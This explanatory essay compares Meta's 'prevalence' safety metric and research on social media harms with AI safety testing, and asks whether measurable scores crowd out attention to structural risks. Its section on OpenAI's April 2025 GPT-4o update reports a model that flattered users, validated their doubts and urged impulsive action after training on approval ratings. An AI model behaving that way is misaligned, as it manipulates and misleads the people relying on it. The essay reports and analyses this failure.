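Researchers who study social media also struggle to find a comparison group, because almost everyone has friends who are online. But they have worked on the problem for about twenty years, and for part of that time the companies published safety figures much like those that AI developers publish now. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates how often people see posts that break its rules. We can compare that rate with the evidence on how the platforms affected their users.

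### A rate per view

Meta calls its main safety figure prevalence. Facebook (2019), as the company was then called, explained that it takes a sample of the occasions on which somebody saw a piece of content, and labels how many of them showed something that breaks its rules:

*prevalence = sampled views of violating content ÷ all sampled views*

Measuring the share of views that go to harmful posts is better than counting the posts, because a post that a million people see gets a million times the weight of one that a single person sees. Facebook compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The rate includes posts that nobody reported and posts that reviewers wrongly left up or removed too late. Unlike a harmless response rate, it comes from live traffic.

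By this measure, Meta did well for several years. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, called prevalence the company's most important metric and put hate speech at about 0.05% of views. At that rate, someone who looked at 300 posts a day would see hate speech about once a week on average. Bullying and harassment fell from 0.14–0.15% of Facebook views in the third quarter of 2021 (Tech Newsday, *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform*, 2021) to 0.08% a year later (Meta, 2022). Outside auditors also concluded that the numbers for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated under Meta's criteria (Meta, *Report of Management on the Internal Controls*, 2022).

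The more recent figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook are harder to interpret.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
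| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first two values come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, which covers the period after Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025. The rate roughly tripled in eighteen months, but we can't tell how much more violence people saw. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes most of that quarter's increase to how reviewers labelled the samples, so the earlier rates may have been too low. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* reports that the company is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, which could shift the numbers again. These changes make the latest value, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, hard to compare with the values for 2024, just as it is hard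 to compare scores from different versions of an AI safety test.

### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence is a share of views, so it falls when people see more harmless content. Suppose a user sees 10,000 posts a month, of which 5 are hate speech. The company then adds a feed of cat videos, and the user watches 10,000 of those a month as well. Prevalence halves from 0.05% to 0.025%, although the user still sees 5 hateful posts and spends far more time on the app. If the user sleeps less as a result, the change has harmed them while improving the safety figure.

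The average can also hide harm that falls on a few people. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside count of abusive comments aimed at American lawmakers. After Meta reduced moderation, violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. A few thousand such comments could persuade someone to leave politics, yet they hardly change a rate calculated over billions of views.

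Most importantly, prevalence counts only posts that break the rules. A teenager who feels worse after looking at a classmate's party photos has seen nothing that Meta would remove. The algorithm that orders each person's feed ranks mostly permitted posts. If it starts ranking angry but permitted arguments above family news, prevalence could stay the same.

### The ranking change of 2018

Facebook announced a change of roughly this kind in January 2018. Its News Feed, the ranked list of posts on a user's home page, would promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for people than talking to each other, and he expected users to spend less time on the site. Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had already cut time on Facebook by roughly 5%.

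*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe how Facebook scored interactions with posts. The documents show that Facebook also had a commercial motive, since comments and other interactions had been declining. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, an argument of 40 significant comments earned a post 1,200 points, more than the 1,000 it would earn from 1,000 likes.

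Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform" after the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists wrote that the approach had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. They also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, so some of the damage could have shown up in prevalence. But prevalence would not count a party's attacks on its opponents if they broke no rules.

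The data scientists proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if that would significantly reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase.

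These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what some parties told them, but weaker evidence that the change made whole countries angrier. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had its own reasons to complain, and parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the period measured began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the ranking changed. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing since long before the company existed.

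### When Facebook came to college

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, estimated Facebook's effect on students from the way it first spread. Between 2004 and 2006, the site opened to one group of American colleges after another. The researchers worked out when it reached 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page, and matched these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

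*effect = change at colleges that got Facebook − change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same*

The subtraction removes permanent differences between colleges, as well as anything that affected students everywhere, such as a recession.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the estimated effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues translate this into a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression. That would be 200 more students on a campus of 10,000.

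The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, which is an advantage here because the estimate covers everyone on campus, including students who never joined but whose social lives changed anyway. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. This fits the researchers' explanation that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, which they could do without anyone posting something that broke a rule.

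More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and their students already reported worse mental health. The method works only if students' mental health would have changed in parallel across the colleges without Facebook. The researchers could check this for the years before Facebook arrived but not afterwards. They also relied on students' own reports, and on average only 37% of those invited answered the survey. Facebook reached all these colleges before it launched the News Feed in September 2006, so the study provides little evidence about ranking.

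### Paying people to quit

A randomized experiment avoids the problem of comparing colleges that differ from one another. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with family and friends. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized views on policy.

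The participants used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month for $102 or less. People who wanted more money might have reacted differently. Everyone who quit also knew they had quit, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

Allcott and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the others for one. Staying off either platform for longer reduced political participation, mostly online, but had no significant effect on polarization, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. A companion paper in 2025 found small improvements in mood, of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

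### Altered feeds before an election

Other teams in the same project, a collaboration between academics and Meta, changed what people saw on the platforms and published their results in 2023. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In a second experiment, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Nyhan and colleagues cut what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarization.

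Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had changed the ranking during the experiment. After the election, Meta took emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, and these reduced the share of misinformation in ordinary feeds by about a quarter. The study had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less misinformation than usual, and readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the two feeds as they existed at the time and had warned that results could differ in other circumstances.

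The experiment fairly tested the algorithm Meta was running at the time, but it is weaker evidence about the one Meta runs in a normal year. The criticism mainly concerns what people saw. It casts less doubt on the finding that attitudes stayed the same, although a sharper contrast between feeds might have produced a larger effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on X during the 2024 campaign. They used a browser tool to move hostile partisan posts up or down in 1,256 people's feeds, and after ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

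### What one person's experiment can't show

All these experiments changed the platform for only a small number of people, so they can miss the effects users have on one another. In an invented example, a social network lowers everyone's well-being on a campus by 3 points because invitations and gossip move online. Students who join get 1 point back by keeping up with the news, which leaves them 2 points worse off than they would be without the network. If researchers pay 50 of the 5,000 users to quit, those 50 lose a point each, and the researchers conclude that the network is good for people.

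The 2018 ranking change shows that a test on a small share of users can also miss an effect. The Polish party changed its posts because the new ranking applied to nearly everyone it wanted to reach. If Facebook had tried the ranking on 1% of users, the party would have had little reason to change anything, and the test couldn't have shown the increase in negative posts. For the same reason, the 2020 experiments can't show how politicians would campaign if every feed were chronological.

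The error can also go the other way. People who quit alone may feel better because they escape an argument that would have ended if everyone had quit. The available estimates don't show a large collective effect on mental health. Facebook's arrival on a whole campus had an effect of 0.085 standard deviations, and individual deactivation had an effect of 0.09. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes in different people more than ten years apart.

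### Would users prefer that nobody had it?

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured a collective effect directly, in money. In 2023, they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would then draw a price at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. Students who exaggerated risked missing an offer they would have accepted, so it was best to answer honestly.

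They then asked about a situation in which all participating students at the same university, including the person answering, would deactivate together. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the average answers of current users.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit while others are also asked to quit for money | $39 | $37 |
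| Amount users would *pay* for everyone to quit together | $24 | $6 |

The last row suggests that the average user would be better off if nobody on campus had the apps, though an economist who saw only the first row would conclude that both apps make their users better off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, meaning a product that people feel pressure to use because others do, even though they would prefer it not to exist.

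The two results fit together because quitting alone means being left out:

*value of using it when others do = value of its existence + cost of being the one left out*

The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 to have everyone quit, so the cost of being left out must be about $79. For Instagram, it is about $53. Students who didn't use the apps would on average pay even more than users to have everyone quit, which supports the idea that use by others harms those who stay away. An ordinary deactivation study can't measure the cost of being left out, because the network still exists for everyone else when its participants quit.

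Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The order reversed when users were asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the app: 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. So the experiment is better evidence that such traps exist than of how many people are in each one.

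The deactivation study may also have overrepresented students who wanted to quit, since only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey joined it. The collective shutdown would happen only if two thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey gave this about a 45% chance. But the result doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of phones or technology companies, because students who were asked the same questions about map apps wanted those apps to exist.

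In a related experiment, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps much more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone. Someone who quits alone can't take their friends to another app.

### How strong is the sceptics' case?

Many researchers doubt that social media has done much harm to mental health. In a study of more than 350,000 adolescents, Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Odgers, a psychologist, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that studies have mostly found no link, or small and mixed ones. She wrote that when researchers do find a link over time, it is often because young people who are already unhappy use social media more or differently.

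Orben (2020) also points out that adults had similar worries about novels, then radio, then comics and television. Each time, researchers started almost from scratch and reached firm conclusions only after the public had moved on to the next technology. A 1941 American study classified more than half of the children it examined as severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, but people no longer worry about radio. Past false alarms are a reason to demand good evidence, though they don't show that the alarm about social media is false.

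The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than one might expect. If half of a group scored 0.085 standard deviations worse on well-being than the other half, which half a person was in would explain only about 0.2% of the variation in scores. So the effect that Braghieri and colleagues consider important is no larger than the association that Orben and Przybylski consider small. An effect that small can still mean 200 more depressed students on a large campus, but it can't be the main reason one teenager is unhappier than another.

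The main dispute is over causation and over differences between people that an average can hide. Braghieri and colleagues found the strongest effects among students whose characteristics, such as sex and age, made mental illness more likely. Other students may have felt better because they had Facebook. The researchers also stress that their results don't show that social media is bad overall, because they didn't measure benefits such as staying in touch with distant friends. Their study also looks at 2005, so it can't settle how Instagram affects 13-year-olds today.

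### What courts have decided

According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta began Project Mercury, a study with the survey firm Nielsen, in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta ended the work and withheld the results, although one of its researchers had written that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The study adds little to the published experiments, because the break was short and participants knew what they were being asked to do. It is relevant here mainly because Meta had evidence about an outcome and published only the rates of harmful posts.

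Juries began deciding such cases in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden the extent of its apps' harm to mental health, and set penalties of $375 million. A day later, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge has since refused to overturn the $6 million verdict in her case (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed.

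In August, the judge in New Mexico ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) quotes his finding that the platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis. The judge didn't order Meta to change its algorithms, because that might conflict with free speech rights and with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Meta said it would appeal.

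Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), the company will also put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours, and limit features such as like counts. Some of the other terms concern harmful posts, but these three deal with time and social comparison, which prevalence does not measure.

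A separate case in New Mexico concerned what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations of the state's consumer law. At the maximum of $5,000 each, that came to $219 billion. The judge reduced the total to $25 billion in October, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

These decisions don't resolve the scientific question. A civil jury decides only what is more likely than not, and the Los Angeles jury considered the harm to just one person. The consumer cases were largely about whether Meta had misled people, which it could have done even if its products were harmless. Companies also settle cases they might have won. Still, a good record on prevalence didn't protect Meta from liability for harms that the metric wasn't designed to detect.

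### Risk assessments in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to make platforms look for such harms before anybody sues. Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how their ranking systems contribute to each risk, then take reasonable steps to reduce it. Outside auditors check their compliance, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

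On paper, this covers nearly everything that prevalence omits, but the law doesn't say how to measure an effect on elections or well-being, and the companies write the assessments themselves. After the first reports became public in late 2024, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the reports concentrated on users' harmful posts and paid too little attention to platform design. A company that already counts violating posts will find it easiest to report on those.

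The European Commission can reject an assessment. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling and automatic playback could harm users' well-being. TikTok could not have resolved that objection by counting violating videos. The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request data from platforms, so outsiders may be able to check the companies' assessments.

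### What carries over to AI

Social media shows that a safety rate can be accurate, audited and improving while the most serious dispute about a product is over content that breaks no rules. If Braghieri and colleagues are right, such content did real harm. But hardly anyone has tested whether people's well-being improves when the prevalence of rule-breaking content falls, so prevalence may still be a useful guide to harm. A lower rate of hate speech is also good in itself, whatever happens to average well-being.

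We can't infer from any of this whether chatbots harm people, or how much. A chatbot conversation is usually private, with no classmates' photos or like counts, so the comparison with peers that seems to have hurt students is mostly absent. A person who gives up a chatbot can also still talk to their friends, so the feeling of being left out that keeps people on Instagram should be weaker.

This effect may be stronger where people compete. A student might prefer to write essays unaided but use a model because the rest of the class does, and a job applicant might do the same with cover letters. Researchers could test for this by asking students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a term, first alone and then with the whole class. If many students demanded money to give it up alone but would pay to have the whole class give it up, they would be in a trap even if every answer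 from the model was accurate and harmless.

The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges would be harder to repeat for chatbots. ChatGPT became available in most countries on the same day, so there was no long period in which similar colleges differed only in whether they had it. Comparing schools that adopt AI tools at different times might help, although many of their students will already be using a chatbot at home. Braghieri and colleagues also had answers to the same health questions from as early as 2000, four years before Facebook existed, but few such records exist for skills like planning an argument.

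## Do measurable statistics crowd out attention to structural risks?

Meta called prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts, its most important metric, yet some of the worst disputes about its platforms concern posts that break no rules. A company that watches one number closely may neglect whatever the number leaves out. Some critics of AI safety testing worry that refusal rates and jailbreak scores, which are easy to produce and compare, may take attention away from structural risks such as dependence on AI or overloaded courts.

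Attention to measured risks crowds out attention to unmeasured ones if it causes the unmeasured ones to get less staff time, money or weight in decisions than they otherwise would. A gap in coverage isn't enough to show this. Suppose a developer has 50 people testing for jailbreaks and two studying dependence. The testing crowds out work on dependence only if the developer would have more than two people studying dependence without the testing. The testing might even have helped, if the developer hired those two people only because its jailbreak team had persuaded managers to take safety seriously.

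### When does rewarding one task hurt another?

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how a reward for one task can draw effort away from another. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. This could make teachers work harder, as supporters expected, and also lead them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to teach what was on the test, as opponents expected.

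In a small version of their model, a developer chooses how much effort to put into measured risks (*e₁*) and unmeasured risks (*e₂*), so as to maximise:

*βe₁ + me₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − γe₁e₂*

Here *β* is the reward for each unit of measured work, such as good publicity for a low jailbreak rate, and *m* is the developer's motive for unmeasured work, which might be conscience or fear of a future scandal. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. If *γ* is positive, the two kinds of work compete, for instance because the same engineers have to do both.

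The developer does best by adding effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. That gives two equations, *β = e₁ + γe₂* and *m = e₂ + γe₁*, and solving them gives:

*e₂ = (m − γβ) ÷ (1 − γ²)*

If *m* is 1, the effort on unmeasured risks is as follows.

| Reward for measured work (*β*) | Efforts compete (*γ* = 0.5) | Efforts are independent (*γ* = 0) | Efforts help each other (*γ* = −0.5) |
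|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

A bigger reward for measured work pushes out unmeasured work only if the two kinds of work compete. If each lowers the cost of the other, the bigger reward increases both. For example, a system that searches live conversations for jailbreaks might also find signs of dependence. Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study the extreme case where the cost depends only on total effort. In that case (*γ* = 1), the developer abandons whichever kind of work pays less.

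Even real crowding out can be worth accepting. When *γ* is 0.5, the developer adds two units of measured work for each unit of unmeasured work it drops. A regulator who considered jailbreaks far more urgent than dependence might welcome that trade.

A fall in attention to unmeasured risks is weak evidence of crowding out, because other causes can produce the same fall. In the model, when the efforts compete, doubling *β* from 0.5 to 1 cuts the effort on unmeasured risks from 1 to 0.67. The effort would fall by the same amount if the two kinds of work were independent and *m* dropped by a third, perhaps because politicians had lost interest.

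### More clocks, more defects

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarm devices and GPS devices. The researchers offered 126 workers a bonus for output, worth about 40% of base pay, and compared the results with periods when the same kind of work earned no bonus. Managers inspected quality lightly and couldn't tell who had made a defective unit. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded its maker. With the bonus, workers produced 16.2% more per hour, and the defect rate rose by 72.4%.

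Most of the effect came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers whose pay already depended on output produced only 3.7% more, and the change in their defect rate could have been due to chance. They were probably working near their limit before the bonus. AI companies that already compete hard on published scores may resemble these workers. If so, one more benchmark would change little, and any crowding out would have happened years ago.

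A 72.4% rise in the defect rate can also be small in absolute terms. If 1% of clocks were defective at first, a worker who used to make 100 clocks would now make about 116, about 2 of them defective. The factory would get 114 good clocks instead of 99, but whether it gained overall would depend on how much a defective clock costs.

Other experiments have found less of a trade-off. Hossain and List had earlier offered an output bonus in one of the same factories, for tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality didn't fall. Experiments in Kenya and India that paid teachers for their students' performance found no harm to results that earned no bonus. Hong and colleagues suggest that people in many of these studies kept up the unrewarded work because their bosses could see it.

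Unmeasured work on AI risks is probably closer to the hidden defects. Outsiders can't see how many hours a company's staff spent thinking about dependence before a release, and the consequences of spending too few may not be visible for years.

### What surveys of safety tests can show

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. Most examined a model's output in isolation, and few looked at how people used a system or how it affected society. The collection predates nearly every model now in use, so it is mainly of historical interest.

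One convenient test can lead to many similar ones. Winogender and WinoBias are benchmarks for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and they check whether a program assumes, say, that a nurse must be "she". Other researchers reused them as general tests of social bias in language models, and others designed tests of image models around the same link between gender and jobs. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of toxicity and misrepresentation, of which 23% measured associations between binary gender and occupation. Several bias benchmarks covered only binary gender or skin colour, leaving out religion, age and disability.

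This may be a small case of crowding out, if researchers who could have studied religious bias chose the ready-made test instead. But perhaps nobody would have studied religious bias anyway. Some gaps probably had simpler causes. Rauh and colleagues found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video, and suggest that text models were tested more partly because those models had spread faster.

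They also argue that economists and sociologists already have suitable methods for measuring wider effects, such as long-term studies and labour market data, while AI researchers prefer automated benchmarks because these are familiar. If that is right, retraining or hiring could close much of the gap in measurement without dropping any benchmarks.

The newer review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* examined 210 benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested for kinds of failure their designers already knew about, and only two were designed to discover entirely unforeseen ones. The main result was a pass or fail rate in 166. Only 72 came with a statement of their blind spots. The review warns that fixed metrics encourage "target fixation", but it didn't test whether people who use these benchmarks pay less attention to anything else.

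Counting benchmarks also makes hard-to-measure risks look more neglected than they are. If a sociologist spends three years interviewing court clerks about AI-written filings, that work isn't counted because it doesn't produce a benchmark. Many structural risks are also well known, so a benchmark designer who leaves one out may still be aware of it. For example, people foresaw that students might rely on chatbots for essays.

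In a simple version of the crowding-out argument, people attend to whatever they can measure. Fairness is one subject on which this can be checked. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) identifies 791 measures of ethical principles in 257 computing papers, and 46% of the measures concern fairness, far more than any other principle. If measures were enough to keep attention on a subject, AI developers would report on bias more thoroughly than on almost anything else.

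### Subjects that developers dropped

Developers report poorly on bias, according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). The team examined 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects. Developers covered sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence, most consistently.

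The yearly figures below show how reporting changed on three of the subjects. Each figure is an average, weighted by the number of models, of the quarterly scores that Reuel and colleagues published for release reports.

| Year | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
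| 2025 (first three quarters) | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Reporting on sensitive content fell along with reporting on the other two subjects, though by less. If tests of sensitive content had crowded out the others, one would expect reporting on it to rise as the others fell. In most quarters, it moved in the same direction as reporting on bias. Both recovered in the third quarter of 2025, to 1.36 for sensitive content and 1.09 for bias, while the score for environmental costs fell to 0.18. This suggests that something affected reporting on both sensitive content and bias, such as how much effort developers put into their reports overall.

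The averages are rough because the mix of developers changes from year to year. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines across successive models from individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic.

Other tests could still have displaced these subjects. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports on matters such as biosecurity, which take up much of a modern system card. A researcher who measured bias in 2022 may now be measuring whether a model helps people make pathogens, and this study couldn't detect that switch. They also excluded effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority, so the study offers no direct evidence on how much attention structural risks receive.

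The team interviewed ten people who work for developers, and their explanations varied. One described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies don't report environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. A third said businesses concentrate on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias does. One interviewee did blame measurement, calling most social impacts "fairly nebulous and hard to measure" compared with sensitive content.

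The reporting of environmental impacts is the clearest evidence that ease of measurement doesn't explain everything. The two models from the last quarter of 2021 both got the maximum score for reporting these impacts, so some developers knew how to report them. One interviewee pointed out that some data centre operators won't disclose their locations, which makes emissions harder to estimate. But energy use didn't become much harder to measure between 2022 and 2025, so the more likely explanation, in terms of the model, is that *m* fell.

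Legal liability may also lead developers to focus on individual answers. A lawyer can show a jury the reply that told a teenager how to hurt himself, but no single reply made employers stop reading cover letters. A company that investigates a diffuse harm may even create evidence against itself, as Meta did with its study of people who stopped using Facebook. Developers might therefore neglect structural risks even without statistics such as the harmless response rate.

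### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between good test results and its own testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on April 24. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

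OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company ran automated tests of ability, behaviour and safety, and asked experienced staff to talk to the model. It then ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of these staff said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results, which it later called "the wrong call".

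One of the measurements had probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it believes such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so a model trained partly to win approval was likely to do well on those tests, whatever its effect on people who used it for months.

This is good evidence that crowding out can happen without competition for effort. The expert testers had time to do their work and noticed something, but their judgement then counted for less because the scores were good. The small model can include this effect if measured work reassures managers and so reduces *m*. Suppose the two kinds of work are independent, but each unit of measured effort lowers *m* by 0.25 from a starting value of 1. Raising *β* from 1 to 2 then cuts the effort on unmeasured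 risks from 0.75 to 0.5.

However, nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the scores. A company that wanted to release an update might have ignored testers' vague doubts anyway, or never asked about them. A rule that stopped a release whenever any tester felt uneasy could also be unworkable. If testers felt uneasy about half of all harmless updates, the rule would block that half for no benefit.

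OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches based on qualitative signals, even when the A/B results look good. The new tests suit sycophancy well, because a grader can find it by reading conversations. The promise is more relevant to structural risks, which may never have a good test. But those risks are also harder for a tester to sense. A tester who spends an afternoon with a chatbot can notice that it flatters people, but probably not that a generation of students will write worse because of it.

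OpenAI had done some research on emotional reliance. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, links to its study of emotional well-being among ChatGPT users and to a randomized trial of chatbot use that it worked on with the MIT Media Lab. But OpenAI admits that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for approving releases. A count of the company's publications would therefore have overstated how much attention the subject got when OpenAI was deciding whether to approve a release.

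### Which risks must developers assess in Europe?

Rules can direct attention more firmly than a company's habits do. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with parts of the AI Act. It is voluntary, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed before its publication on July 10, 2025, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

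The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's list to draw on includes risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power.

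A developer can then decide that a risk on the longer list isn't systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose millions of students came to depend on a new model for essay help that a two-year-old model could give equally well. On a strict reading, the new model's developer could leave this risk out, however serious it was, because it isn't specific to the newest capabilities. The Code treats a model's reach as a contributing factor, which isn't enough by itself to make a risk systemic.

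Ease of measurement has some influence on how the Code treats risks. For each of the four compulsory risks, the Code requires developers to define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do. For other risks, developers may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. Developers may also use qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", which leaves room for risks that can't be quantified.

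The four compulsory risks in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice don't seem to have been chosen because they were easy to measure. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for such risks as still in development. Hundreds of measures of discrimination exist, yet the Code's third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) criticizes that change.

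The drafters apparently reasoned that discrimination doesn't arise mainly from the capabilities unique to the most advanced models. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reply that a systemic risk can also come from large numbers of people using a model, and they point out that the AI Act's lead negotiators shared this view. The three, all critics of the draft, suspect pressure from industry. At a workshop on the Code, one participant had spoken of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation, but one remark is weak evidence of the drafters' motives. There is also a straightforward case for the final list, since a biological attack could kill thousands of people before anyone could respond.

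In this case, attention seems to have come before measurement. Assessing the four risks became compulsory first, and officials and companies are still working out how to do it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes signatories discussing how to forecast dangerous capabilities and identify scenarios for manipulation. This order of events makes surveys of tests harder to interpret. A risk may have many tests because people were already worried about it, and the tests may not have reduced their concern about other risks.

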